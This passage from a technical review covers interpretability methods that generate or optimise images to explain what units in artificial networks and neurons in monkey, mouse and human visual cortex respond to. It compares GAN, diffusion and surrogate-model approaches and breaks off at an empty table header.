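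The best check of whether the search found what the neurons normally respond to comes from the primary visual cortex, V1. Neurons there respond to edges at particular angles, which researchers can measure separately with striped patterns. In six experiments on V1 sites in another monkey, the angles in the generated images correlated with the separately measured ones at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.01 after shuffling.

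For the later region, Ponce and colleagues tested whether the generated images predicted responses to new photographs. They chose photographs at near, middle and far distances from a site's generated image, measured by fc6 responses. The near photographs drove the neurons most and the far ones least, although the generated image drove them more than any of the photographs. So for these sites, in three monkeys, the best input carried information about responses to ordinary inputs, which bears on the objection to pixel searches that the best input can be untypical.

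But when Ponce and colleagues moved, resized and rotated images, the order of a neuron's responses to photographs changed less than the order of its responses to generated images. Repeated searches on the same neuron gave different images with recurring parts. For one neuron, searches on three different days produced a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown shape with dark spots.

### Two generators on the same neuron

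All the monkey experiments described so far used DeePSiM, so the images might reflect what DeePSiM generates easily. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) compared it with BigGAN, which generates realistic objects from a code of 256 numbers. Half of these numbers set the class of object, and the other half set details such as size and angle. DeePSiM's images look more like textures, but it reproduced arbitrary photographs much more faithfully, because BigGAN tends to generate an object whatever the target is.

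Wang and Ponce ran a CMA-ES search in each generator at the same time, on the same site, with the two sets of images mixed at random. Changes in the monkey's attention or in the recording therefore affected both searches. They adjusted the starting width of the cloud to suit each generator but did not change the other settings. Some DeePSiM searches used only the about 500 directions of the generator's code that account for most of the variation in its images. This made the searches more efficient without changing the outcome. Wang and Ponce kept 154 paired sessions from two monkeys. They counted a search as successful if two consecutive rounds produced significantly higher responses than the first two rounds.

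| Visual area | DeePSiM successes | BigGAN successes |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (early) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 (intermediate) | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex (late) | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

BigGAN's first images drove the neurons more strongly than DeePSiM's in all three areas, which left BigGAN less room to improve. But DeePSiM ended with higher responses in V1 and V4, so having less room to improve can't explain BigGAN's failures there. In the late area, the two ended with similar responses, and when both searches succeeded, BigGAN took fewer rounds (an average of 17.7, versus 22.3 for DeePSiM).

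Wang and Ponce describe the result as a difference in alignment between the neurons and the latent spaces. A neuron's response to *G*(*z*) forms a landscape over the codes. If small changes to the code make small changes to the features that drive the neuron, the landscape is smooth and CMA-ES can climb it. If each change to the code alters several of those features at once, the landscape is rugged, even if it contains a good image. BigGAN's images contain plenty of edges, so it may fail in V1 because the search can't control those edges well through the code, rather than because BigGAN can't produce them.

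Wang and Ponce argue that BigGAN isn't simply harder to steer than DeePSiM, because it would then have lost in every area, and it didn't. The argument is fair, but they concede that the generators differ in design, training and the kind of code they take, and that the study doesn't show which difference matters.

In artificial networks, DeePSiM drove units to higher responses than BigGAN did in every layer, though the gap narrowed in later layers. This included the final layer of object classifiers, where one might expect BigGAN's realistic objects to have the advantage.

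### When the generators disagree

For one site in the late area, the DeePSiM search ended at an image of a brown curved surface, and the BigGAN search ended at a bird-like creature on grass. The site fired about equally for both. A researcher using only BigGAN might have concluded that the site responds to birds. Wang and Ponce favour the curve as the explanation, because the bird's neck has a similar one.

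They argue that the two images generally differ as a whole but share a small part that drives the neuron. These sites could instead be polysemantic and respond to unrelated things. The average evidence for shared parts is significant but slight. On a measure of image similarity taken from another network, two images from the same site scored 0.414 on average and two from different sites scored 0.397, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 in each group. Many sites could be polysemantic without changing those averages much.

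Images can also get equal scores when the responses to them differ in timing. In the late area, DeePSiM's optimised images produced more firing in the first 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and BigGAN's produced more from 110 milliseconds onwards. The search added up all the spikes between 50 and 200 milliseconds, so its scores didn't reflect this difference.

Researchers can check whether a search reached a peak by measuring the response around its final code. Wang and Ponce did this with BigGAN, moving in both directions along 10 to 20 axes. After searches that had raised the response strongly, 52% of the axes that affected the response showed a hump and 12% a steady slope, which means that better images lay further along. After weaker searches, 25% showed a hump and 36% a slope. But a hump shows only that no better image is nearby in that generator's latent space. The highest response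 found is a lower limit on the component's maximum response, and a search cannot find features that the generator cannot produce.

Wang and Ponce recommend using several generators for this reason. But agreement between DeePSiM and BigGAN is weaker support than it may seem, because both were trained on the same photo collection, ImageNet, and may be unable to generate some of the same things.

The limit matters even more in a search for separating inputs. If a generator always drew curved animals with equally thick fur, no search algorithm could separate components A and B of the invented example, because they would respond identically to every image, as they did to the photographs in which curves and fur went together.

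## Diffusion models as the source of candidate images

A diffusion model builds an image gradually, whereas DeePSiM and BigGAN turn a latent code into an image in one pass. In training, it learns to estimate an original photograph from copies mixed with different amounts of random noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and repeatedly estimates the clean image, moves part of the way towards that estimate, and adds a little fresh noise. The noise is gone after anywhere from a few to a thousand of these steps. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion also give the network an encoding of a written prompt at every step, which pulls the estimates towards what the prompt describes. To save computation, they work on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder turns the result into pixels.

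A search can steer this process towards images that drive a component either by optimising the prompt and leaving the denoising unchanged, or by adjusting the image at each denoising step to strengthen the component's response.

### Optimising the prompt

A text encoder normally receives one vector for each token of the prompt, taken from a fixed vocabulary. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, replaced some of these with free vectors, known as a soft prompt, and adjusted them by gradient ascent:

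t* = argmax E_z[ s(G(z, t)) ]

Here *G*(*z*, *t*) is the image that the diffusion model makes from starting noise *z* and prompt *t*, and E_z is the average over different noise. If *z* stayed fixed, the search could settle on a prompt that works only for that noise, so DiffExplainer draws new noise at every step of the search. The gradient has to pass back through the whole denoising process, which can take hundreds of steps, so the method uses a faster diffusion model that needs fewer than ten. Ordinary words can stay in the prompt to narrow the search, such as starting it with "the shape of" to look for shapes that drive a component.

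For one classifier's "padlock" class, DiffExplainer produced a pattern of wood with no padlock in it. This suggests that the classifier had learned to recognise padlocks partly by the doors and gates they hang on.

Soft prompts don't have to correspond to any words, so people can't read them. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, search for a prompt made of real words instead. One step of the search goes as follows:

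1. The search takes a sentence with some fixed text and some blanks, and puts a soft prompt in front of it. The soft prompt is the only thing it adjusts.
2. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, reads both and scores every word in its vocabulary for each blank.
3. A function called Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. Choosing a word would normally block the gradient, but this function provides an approximate one.
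4. A table translates the chosen words into the vocabulary of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, and Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed sentence.
5. The classifier processes the image, and the gradient of the loss travels back through the entire chain to the soft prompt.

The loss has two parts:

L = Σₖ ℓ(nₖ) − Σᵢ log Pᵢ(yᵢ)

In the first part, *n*ₖ is the response of target unit *k*, and ℓ(*n*) is −*n* for an inner unit or −log *n* for a class probability, so minimising this part raises the responses. On its own, it gave the soft prompt too weak a gradient because the chain is so long. The second part uses a shorter path, through BERT alone. *P*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ) is the probability BERT gives to *y*ᵢ, the word that has worked best so far in blank *i*, so minimising this part makes BERT more likely to choose that word again.

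The "best so far" word is the one with the lowest average loss over all the times BERT has chosen it. Suppose "snow" is the best so far, with an average loss of 1.5, and "lamp" has had losses of 2.6, 2.4 and 0.4. The last loss is lower than 1.5, but the average for "lamp" is 1.8, so one lucky image isn't enough to replace "snow".

Carnemolla and colleagues tested the prompts on 30 ImageNet classes. For 15 of them, people had labelled the features that the classifier relies on as core (part of the object), and for the other 15 as spurious (such as the background). For each kind of prompt, they generated 100 images per class and counted how many activated that class.

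| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the class | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 |

DEXTER averaged about 75 overall and DiffExplainer about 40. This comparison may be unfair to DiffExplainer, because its soft prompts can carry information that captions lose. The comparison with the class name is more informative, because it shows that the name works almost as well as an optimised prompt when the classifier relies on the object itself. The search helps mainly with the spurious classes, where the classifier responds to something other than the named object. Results varied widely between classes, and DEXTER's average fell to 11.8 without the second part of the loss.

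In one study, 100 participants compared both methods' images with heatmaps of the regions the classifier had used. They found matches in meaning or context more often with DEXTER, and matches in shape, texture or colour more often with DiffExplainer. This difference is plausible, since a prompt of a few real words can name a scene more easily than it can specify a texture. The difficulty with textures could be a serious limitation for inner components, many of which respond to patterns without names.

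### The images a search should produce

Zhou and colleagues began by asking which collection of images would best explain a component, rather than looking for a better prompt, and derived their method, EnergyDPS, from the answer. They required the images to drive the component to a chosen average response, *m*, and otherwise to be as close as possible to natural images.

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of image *x* among natural images, and *q*(*x*) its probability in the collection. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far *q* is from *p*:

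KL(q‖p) = E_q[ log( q(x) / p(x) ) ]

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The task is to make it as small as possible while keeping E_q[*s*(*x*)], the average response in the collection, at *m* or above. The solution is the exponentially tilted distribution:

q_β(x) = p(x) e^{βs(x)} / Z

Here β is a number of zero or more, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why nothing does better, take logarithms, which gives log(*q*_β/*p*) = β*s* − log *Z*. For any collection *q*, it follows that

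KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + βE_q[s] − log Z

If *q* meets the requirement, the last two terms add up to at least β*m* − log *Z*. The first term can't be negative, and it is zero only if *q* is *q*_β. So if β is set to give *q*_β an average response of exactly *m*, every other collection that meets the requirement has a larger divergence from natural images than *q*_β does.

The number β sets how much a strong response counts, since raising the response by one unit multiplies an image's weight by e^β. Suppose that 90% of natural images give a response of 0, 9% give 5 and 1% give 10, for an average of 0.55. With β at 0.5, the weights become 0.9, 0.09 × e^2.5 and 0.01 × e^5, or 0.90, 1.10 and 1.48. The three groups now make up 26%, 31% and 43% of the collection, and the average response is 5.8. Images within a group keep their relative probabilities, so the images that give a 10 are still mostly ordinary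 for that group.

At β = 0, the collection contains only natural images. The average response rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of the response, so each attainable *m* above the natural average corresponds to only one β.

### One run of EnergyDPS

Nobody can list all natural images and reweight them, so EnergyDPS uses a diffusion model in place of *p* and steers it as it generates images. Neither the diffusion model nor the network under study needs further training.

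1. The run starts from pure noise, *x*_N.
2. At step *i*, the diffusion network estimates *û*, the direction in which the noisy image *x*ᵢ would become more probable. EnergyDPS uses it to predict the finished image: *x̂*₀ = (*x*ᵢ + (1 − ᾱᵢ)*û*) / √ᾱᵢ. The number ᾱᵢ describes how much of the image has emerged from the noise, and rises from near 0 to 1 over the run.
3. An ordinary denoising step mixes *x*ᵢ with *x̂*₀ and adds some fresh noise, which gives *x*′.
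4. The network under study processes *x̂*₀. EnergyDPS calculates how the component's response would change with each number in *x*ᵢ, and adds a push in the direction that raises it: *x*ᵢ₋₁ = *x*′ + ζᵢβ∇*s*(*x̂*₀), where ζᵢ is a step size.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until no noise is left.

Each run starts from different noise, so several runs produce a sample of different images.

EnergyDPS measures the response to the predicted image because the network under study was trained only on clean images. *DAM* (2024), an earlier method that generates 3D shapes to explain shape classifiers, instead trains a second classifier on noisy shapes, because gradients from a classifier trained on clean shapes can mislead the search while the input is still mostly noise.

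Relying on a predicted image makes the sampling less accurate. Early in a run, the same noisy image could still turn into many different pictures. An exact method would average e^{βs} over all of them, whereas EnergyDPS uses the response to one predicted image, which at that stage is a blurred mixture. Zhou and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the algorithm samples *q*_β, and acknowledge that EnergyDPS only approximates it. Learning the exact correction would require separate training for every component and every β, which is impractical for thousands of features. In their experiments, they also switched the push off whenever the response passed a cap. This prevents extreme responses but departs further from *q*_β, which gives higher responses more weight without limit.

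### How other searches depart from this target

Top-*k* retrieval, which keeps the photographs with the strongest responses, replaces the gradual weighting with a cut-off. Suppose that responses to photographs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the cut-off is 3. The retrieved photographs have an average response of only 3.28, because most are just above the cut-off. Raising the cut-off to 3.1 would remove 28% of them. Tilting to the same average shifts the whole bell curve up to 3.28 and preserves its spread, so a small change in β changes the collection only slightly. Retrieval also can't return an image that isn't in the dataset.

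Pixel optimisation departs from the target in two ways. First, maximising *s*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*) is the same as finding the peak of e^{s(x)−λR(x)}, so it replaces the probability of natural images with e^{−λR(x)}, a factor built from a hand-made penalty. Second, it returns the peak instead of a sample, and the peak can be unlike typical samples. For example, if the pixels in television static vary independently around mid-grey, following a normal distribution, the most probable frame is plain grey, but no frame anyone sees will look plain grey. This is one way to understand why the best input for a component can be so untypical.

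Prompt optimisation samples from a good model of natural images, but only from distributions that some prompt can produce. Zhou and colleagues prove that its images are further from natural ones than *q*_β is at the same average response. The extra distance is at least the divergence between *q*_β and the closest distribution a prompt can produce. The theorem doesn't determine how large this gap is for a real component. In one test on an inner feature, DEXTER's best image reached a response of 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15.

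Adding a second objective can also change what the images show. To test whether a feature is spurious, DiffExplainer visualises it by rewarding the class probability along with the feature's response. Zhou and colleagues similarly used EnergyDPS to reward both a feature's response and a match with a description of a great white shark. The response stayed between 16 and 18 as the match rose from 4 to 41, but the images changed dramatically. A strong response therefore leaves much of an image undetermined, and the second objective can determine the rest.

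Whether these departures from the tilted distribution are faults depends on the purpose of the search. A peak is the right target for finding the highest response a component can give. The tilted distribution is a better guide to what the component responds to among images that could plausibly occur.

The images that activate a feature can also vary with the strength of its response. For one feature, EnergyDPS images with weaker responses showed green surfaces and white lines like those of a tennis court, often with no ball. In images with stronger responses, a tennis ball was the main element and the surroundings varied more. A search for only the strongest response could have missed the court.

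### Tests on DINOv3 features

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a general-purpose image network from Meta. They trained a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, on one of its middle layers and randomly chose 100 transcoder features from those with high activations. They compared EnergyDPS with DiffExplainer and with MACO, the pixel method that fixes the strength of every wave. For a fair comparison, they tuned each method to activate each feature about as strongly as the four ImageNet photographs that activate it most.

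Two programs, QualiCLIP and NRQM, estimated the quality of each image without a reference image. Four people and two AI models also rated the images without knowing which method had made them. Each rater saw four images for a feature, described what the images had in common, and scored how clearly they showed it, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very clearly).

| Measure | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
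|---|---|---|---|
| Feature's response | 16.5 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| QualiCLIP | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| NRQM | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Four human raters | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

The human scores in the table are averages of the four individual scores that Zhou and colleagues list. Their summary gives slightly different figures (1.92, 1.95 and 2.92), and they don't explain the difference.

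EnergyDPS got the best scores from both image-quality programs, NRQM and QualiCLIP, and from the human and AI raters, but the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. EnergyDPS only narrowly beat DiffExplainer on NRQM. For features from a later layer, EnergyDPS and MACO had nearly the same QualiCLIP score (0.428 and 0.427), though EnergyDPS scored much higher on NRQM. Both programs measure how good an image looks, so a sharp photograph of the wrong thing would also score well.

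EnergyDPS's lead over MACO in the human ratings depends heavily on one rater. The four raters put EnergyDPS ahead by 0.13, 0.34, 2.55 and 0.42 points. Without the third rater, who gave MACO almost the lowest possible score, the average lead is 0.30 points. The lead over DiffExplainer is more consistent, ranging from 0.46 to 1.42 points.

The raters also judged only whether four images had something in common. The most important question, which nobody tested, is whether knowing what the images shared helped raters predict the feature's response to a new image, as Fel and colleagues tested with hidden squares. The raters didn't score the four best photographs either, so the study can't show that generated images are clearer than photographs. The study is a May 2026 preprint in which the method's inventors test it themselves, and an independent test of prediction would tell us much more.

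Zhou and colleagues also used EnergyDPS to compare the features with 100 ordinary neurons. GPT-5.4, the only rater in this comparison, scored 74% of the features above 2.5, but only 28% of the neurons. This fits the idea that individual neurons respond to several different things, which would make four images generated for the same neuron look unrelated.

EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer. Searching all of ImageNet took 4,252 seconds, but a single pass can record the responses of every feature at once, so retrieval takes less time per feature when many features are studied.

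### What a natural-image model can hide

The main objection to all these methods is that a component may respond to something that never appears in natural photographs. By the formula for *q*_β, if one image is a million times less probable than another, it needs a response 13.8/β higher to appear equally often. At β = 0.5, that is almost 28 units, more than the entire response in the DINOv3 tests. If a component responds slightly to dogs and strongly to a strange grid of dots, EnergyDPS may therefore produce convincing pictures of dogs. These pictures would accurately show how the component behaves on photographs, but a reader could easily mistake them for a full account of what it detects.

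Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss unnatural patterns that affect the network. They argue that natural images are still the right reference for a network trained on them, and that people need recognisable images to understand anything. They also found that guidance can pull the images far from what the diffusion model normally produces. On a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, two unguided sets were 0.3 apart, while the distance between guided and unguided images rose from 30 to 65 as a feature's average response rose from 6 to 16. This shows that guidance changed the images, but not that it could have made them unnatural if the feature responded most to unnatural patterns.

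Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how hard the problem is to detect. They replaced the diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 images of faces, which should be a poor choice for most of the 100 features. The QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and NRQM from 6.78 to 6.74, but the face model still beat MACO on both. Zhou and colleagues take the drop as evidence that a narrow model distorts the explanations. Its small size also suggests that these scores are a poor way to tell a suitable model from an unsuitable one.

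Running EnergyDPS on networks like those Nguyen and colleagues trained on shuffled, recoloured or blurred objects would directly test how unnatural the diffusion model allows images to be. The diffusion model used in the DINOv3 tests was also trained on ImageNet, so it may miss the same kinds of images as DeePSiM and BigGAN.

A researcher can run a pixel search on the same component. If it finds a coherent pattern that the diffusion images lack, the diffusion model may be leaving out something the component responds to. A higher response alone isn't enough to show this, because static can raise the response of almost any component.

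### Features inside the diffusion model

In all of this work, the diffusion model supplies images for studying another network. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) instead applies activation maximisation to a diffusion model's own features. It uses an existing sparse autoencoder to study one layer of a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on images in 50 artistic styles.

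A feature in a diffusion model can play different roles at different stages of denoising, so one method first identified up to three stages at which each feature was most often among the 20 most active. It then used the model to generate a starting image while adding the feature's direction to the layer's responses. Finally, it adjusted the compressed image by gradient ascent for 100 steps, with penalties to keep the image's values within the range that the decoder handles well.

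Every search tried without a starting image ended in noise. When a starting image was used, feature 9984 produced coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right, at every stage and from different starting images. The training images that activated it most had no object or texture in common, but they shared this diagonal composition, which is hard to notice without the optimised images. Another feature produced human figures at two of its three stages. Searches on single channels of the layer mostly gave confusing results, such as a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers.

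The results are promising but preliminary, because Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the images by eye and studied only one layer of one model. They also used different penalties for features and for channels, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole difference between the two. The strongest image for the diagonal feature drove its activation to 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal operation, so here again the best input may not be a typical one.

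Other work examines diffusion models without searching for inputs. *DifFRACT* (2026) ran 100,000 prompts through the image generator FLUX.1 and recorded which ones activated each feature most at each of its four denoising steps. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) tracks the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points in the denoising process. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) trains a language model to answer questions about an unfinished image using only the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5. Its answers were more accurate than those of a vision-language model that saw the image decoded at the same step, and accuracy was low when the activations came from a different image. The activations therefore contain information about the image that is not yet easy to see in the decoded picture.

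## Searching through a model of the responses

Evolving images while recording from a brain takes hours for each neuron or site, and the search has no gradients to follow. A surrogate model avoids both problems. The experimenter shows a fixed set of images, records many neurons at once, and trains a model to predict each neuron's response to any image. The search then runs on the model, and the experimenter tests only the images it finds on the brain.

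Most surrogates combine an existing image network with a simple readout:

ŝ(x) = w · f(x)

Here *f*(*x*) is the response of one or more of the network's layers to image *x*, and *w* is a list of weights, one per entry of *f*(*x*). The experimenter fits only *w*, usually by ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. Recorded responses to about a thousand images can be enough.

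### The first tests in mice and monkeys

In 2019, neuroscientists introduced the procedure in mice as an "inception loop". On the first day, they showed five awake mice 5,000 photographs once each and another 100 ten times each, while a microscope recorded more than 2,000 V1 neurons per mouse. They then trained a network from scratch to predict the recorded responses. The network had three layers shared by all the neurons and a separate readout for each, and it reached 77.8% of the accuracy that the noise in the recordings allowed. Overnight, they used gradient ascent to find the image that the network predicted would most excite each of 150 well-predicted neurons per mouse, and showed the mice these images over the following days.

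Predicted and measured responses correlated at 0.68 on average, even without averaging over repeats. The experimenters also made images with a linear model fitted to the same neurons. Of the 750 neurons, 569 responded more strongly to the network's image, 228 of them significantly, while only ten responded significantly more strongly to the linear model's image. In one mouse, they also tested the best of 5,000 new photographs, cropped and matched to the synthetic image in size, position and contrast. Of 150 neurons, 114 responded more strongly to the synthetic image, 52 of them significantly, while 11 responded significantly more strongly to the photograph.

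Many of the images surprisingly contained corners, checkerboards or curved strokes, although the standard account of V1 is that its neurons respond best to small striped patches. In the same mouse, 131 of 150 neurons responded more strongly to the images than to the best striped patch. Later work, such as *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, uses the same loop to study which changes to an image do not affect a neuron's response.

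In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019), Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo studied area V4 in macaques, using a surrogate built on AlexNet, an early image classifier. They had two goals, both already set out in their 2018 conference paper, *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis*. The first was to "stretch" a single site by pushing its firing rate above the highest rate that natural images produced. The second was to control a whole population of sites independently.

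The second goal is harder when the sites respond to overlapping parts of the image. If two sites respond to separate parts, an experimenter can drive one by putting a pattern in its part and leaving the other part blank, but this doesn't show which patterns each site responds to most. When the parts overlap, the experimenter has to find a pattern that drives one site and not the other. Bashivan and colleagues achieved some independent control of overlapping sites, but describe the method as "not yet perfect".

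*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) extended this to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the late visual region. In one test, the experimenters used the surrogate to alter 50 photographs so that one of seven recorded sites would respond more while the other six stayed at their natural level. They did this for three of the sites in turn. In four other experiments, on three monkeys, they aimed for a prescribed mixture of changes across ten neurons. The measured activity moved several times as far in the intended direction as in other directions. These recordings show that a surrogate can find inputs that separate the responses of neurons in a brain.

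### How a search exploits the surrogate's errors

An image can score highly because it drives the neuron or because the surrogate is wrong about it, and the search can't tell which. Write the surrogate's score as ŝ = *s* + *e*, the true response plus an error. If the two vary independently around zero and follow normal distributions, then the images with a given score have an average true response of

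ŝ × Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(e))

Suppose the true response has a standard deviation of 1 and the surrogate's error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Images with a predicted response of 5 then have a true response of 4 on average. If the error has a standard deviation of 2, that average is only 1. Testing the surrogate on held-out photographs measures its errors on photographs, but the search then moves away from photographs to images on which nobody has measured the errors.

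### Equal prediction, unequal control

*Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two surrogates for sites in the face-selective patches of macaque IT. One used a standard ResNet-50, and the other used an adversarially robust ResNet-50, which had learned to classify images correctly even when they were altered slightly to cause errors. The two surrogates were fitted to the sites' responses to 800 photographs and predicted the responses to new photographs about equally well.

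To test control, Prince and colleagues used feature accentuation, which *Dissecting visual population codes with brain-guided feature accentuation* (2024) had already applied to surrogates of human fMRI responses. The method starts from a photograph instead of noise and follows the surrogate's gradient until the predicted response reaches a chosen level, above or below the response to the original. The researchers made 11 versions of each of ten photographs, with predicted responses rising in steps, and showed them to the monkey the next day. If the surrogate has captured what drives the neuron, the measured responses should rise in the same order.

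For the robust network's images, the intended and measured responses had an average correlation of 0.855 at the five most reliable sites, compared with 0.470 for the standard network's images. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 for the robust network and 0.308 for the standard one. The robust network's changes emphasised the outlines of faces, while the standard network's emphasised textures such as hair and fur.

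A correlation doesn't measure how far a response moved. A neuron whose response changed by only a tenth of the intended amount each time would still have a correlation of 1 if the recording had no noise. So these results show that the robust network could reliably steer the neurons' responses up and down, but not that it could set them to an exact level.

Prince and colleagues also made controversial images, for which one surrogate predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the recordings.

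Five sites per monkey is a small sample, and in face patches a network that emphasises the outlines of faces has an obvious advantage. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reported a broader test in five macaques, recording from V3, V4 and the front of IT and using surrogates built on ten networks. All except AlexNet predicted the responses to new photographs with similar accuracy, but the images they produced differed substantially. Only the adversarially trained networks, which included a ResNet and a vision transformer, consistently controlled the neurons, and for some sites the correlation exceeded 0.8. The advantage therefore isn't limited to face patches or to one network design.

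### Why a good predictor can fail at control

In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap between prediction and control to how *w* is fitted. Prediction only requires *w* · *x* to be about right for natural images, but control moves the image in the direction of *w* itself, so errors in *w* that don't affect prediction can make control fail.

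An invented example with two image features shows how. In photographs, a coarse feature has a standard deviation of 10 and a fine one has a standard deviation of 0.1. The neuron responds only to the coarse feature, so its true weights are (1, 0). In ordinary least squares, the typical error in a weight is the noise's standard deviation divided by the product of √*n* and the feature's standard deviation, where *n* is the number of images. With 800 photographs and a noise standard deviation of 8.5, the error is about 0.03 for the coarse weight and 3 for the fine one. The photographs vary so little in the fine feature that they provide very little information about its weight.

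Suppose the fitted weights are (1, 3). On photographs, the error adds a variation of 0.3 to a response that varies by 10, so the correlation between the predicted and true responses is still above 0.999. Moving an image one unit in the direction of the fitted weights changes its features by (0.32, 0.95). The surrogate predicts that the neuron's response will rise by 3.16, but it rises by only 0.32, because most of the change is a fine pattern that doesn't affect the neuron.

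This matches what Wang and colleagues observed. The networks that failed at control tended to add fine, high-frequency patterns to the images, but some of them could predict which images made by other networks would work. In the example, the model correctly predicts a rise of 1 for an image made by raising only the coarse feature by 1.

Ridge regression should help because its penalty shrinks the most uncertain weights first, but small errors can still add up across the thousands of features in an image network. In the example, a penalty of 100 would cut the fine weight from 3 to about 0.2, which nearly fixes the problem. With a thousand fine features, each with a weight that is wrong by 0.2, the squared errors add up to 40. The neuron's response then changes by about a fortieth of the predicted amount, even though the predictions still correlate with the true response at above 0.99. Wang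 and colleagues use random matrix theory to work out how the number of images, the number of features and the noise determine which weights go wrong.

The regression alone can't explain why adversarial training helps, since the experimenters fitted both kinds of network the same way. Adversarial training probably helps because adding a faint, fine pattern to an image changes a robust network's features little, so errors in the fitted weights have less effect on the predicted response.

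### Surrogates of human brain areas

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, looked for the same weakness in surrogates of human fMRI responses. They used 14 standard networks and several robust versions of ResNet-50 to predict the responses of areas selective for faces, bodies and places. For each image, they searched for the small change δ that altered the prediction most:

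max |ŝ(x + δ) − ŝ(x)|, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε was low enough that people in a pilot experiment couldn't see the change. The networks were almost equally accurate, but their sensitivity to these changes differed widely, and the robust networks were much more stable. In one example, a barely visible change to a photograph of a face pushed the predicted response of the face area far outside its expected range, while the same noise with its pixels shuffled had almost no effect.

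Nobody showed these altered images to people in a scanner, and McNeal and Ratan Murty acknowledge that the effect of such noise on the brain is unknown. Their claim that the predictions are wrong therefore depends on the reasonable assumption that an invisible change leaves the brain's response about the same.

They also found that changes designed for one standard network generally had little effect on the others, while those designed for robust networks carried over better. That suggests an easy safeguard, which *NeuroVolve* uses. It optimises images with a surrogate built on one network, BLIP, and then checks them with another built on CLIP. An image that scores well only because of a quirk of BLIP will probably score poorly on the CLIP surrogate. But both surrogates learn from recordings of the same people, so they may share errors that come from those recordings. A good score on the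 second surrogate is also still a prediction, not a measurement of the brain.

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, tested generated images in the scanner. Their model predicts fMRI responses from about 78,000 values taken from 21 layers of Inception V3, an image classifier. They fitted it to recordings of people watching two hours of film clips, then used the Fourier method of activation maximisation to make images for individual voxels (the small volumes of tissue a scanner measures) and for five whole brain areas. The images for voxels in face-selective areas contained eyes and mouths, and those for voxels in scene-selective areas contained streets and buildings.

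The objective was a separating one. After putting the weights for each area on a common scale, Shinkle and Lescroart subtracted the average of all five areas:

w₁ − (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅)/5 = ⅘ [ w₁ − (w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅)/4 ]

The right-hand side shows that, apart from a constant, this is the same as driving one area while suppressing the average of the other four. Their images therefore emphasise what is distinctive about an area and may leave out much of what normally drives it.

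When two of the volunteers saw the images in the scanner, four of the five areas in each person responded more strongly to the images made for them than to those made for the other areas. The difference was significant for the face, body and scene areas in the first volunteer, but only for the face area in the second. Another experiment used images based on the average of four people and showed them to four others. The face area, the body area and V3 (an earlier visual area) responded significantly more to the images made for them, and the scene area responded only slightly more. The evidence that the images were selective is therefore good for the face area and mixed for the rest. The tests compared the synthetic images only with one another, so they don't show whether the images drove an area more strongly than photographs would.

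### Describing monkey neurons in words

Someone still has to interpret an optimised image. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used a language model to do this, then tested its descriptions with new images. They used surrogates, which they call digital twins, of 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons in macaques.

1. The surrogate predicted each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs, which gave the 15 strongest and the 15 weakest images for that neuron.
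2. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a model that handles both images and text, described every photograph in detail. It then read the 15 descriptions in each set and summarised what they had in common. For one V4 neuron, the strongest images shared a glossy, round, eye-like shape.
3. The model turned the summary into prompts, and an image generator, Imagen 4.0, made new images from them.
4. A search moved, rotated and resized each new image to suit the neuron, because the summaries were poor at specifying position and scale.
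5. The surrogate predicted the neuron's response to the result.

Each neuron goes through these steps once, so the responses to the new images aren't used to improve the description. As a baseline, Lad and colleagues adjusted random photographs in the same way. For suppression, they tested only neurons with enough background activity to suppress. The table gives the share of neurons for which the best image passed the threshold.

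| Area and aim | Threshold among photographs | From descriptions | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
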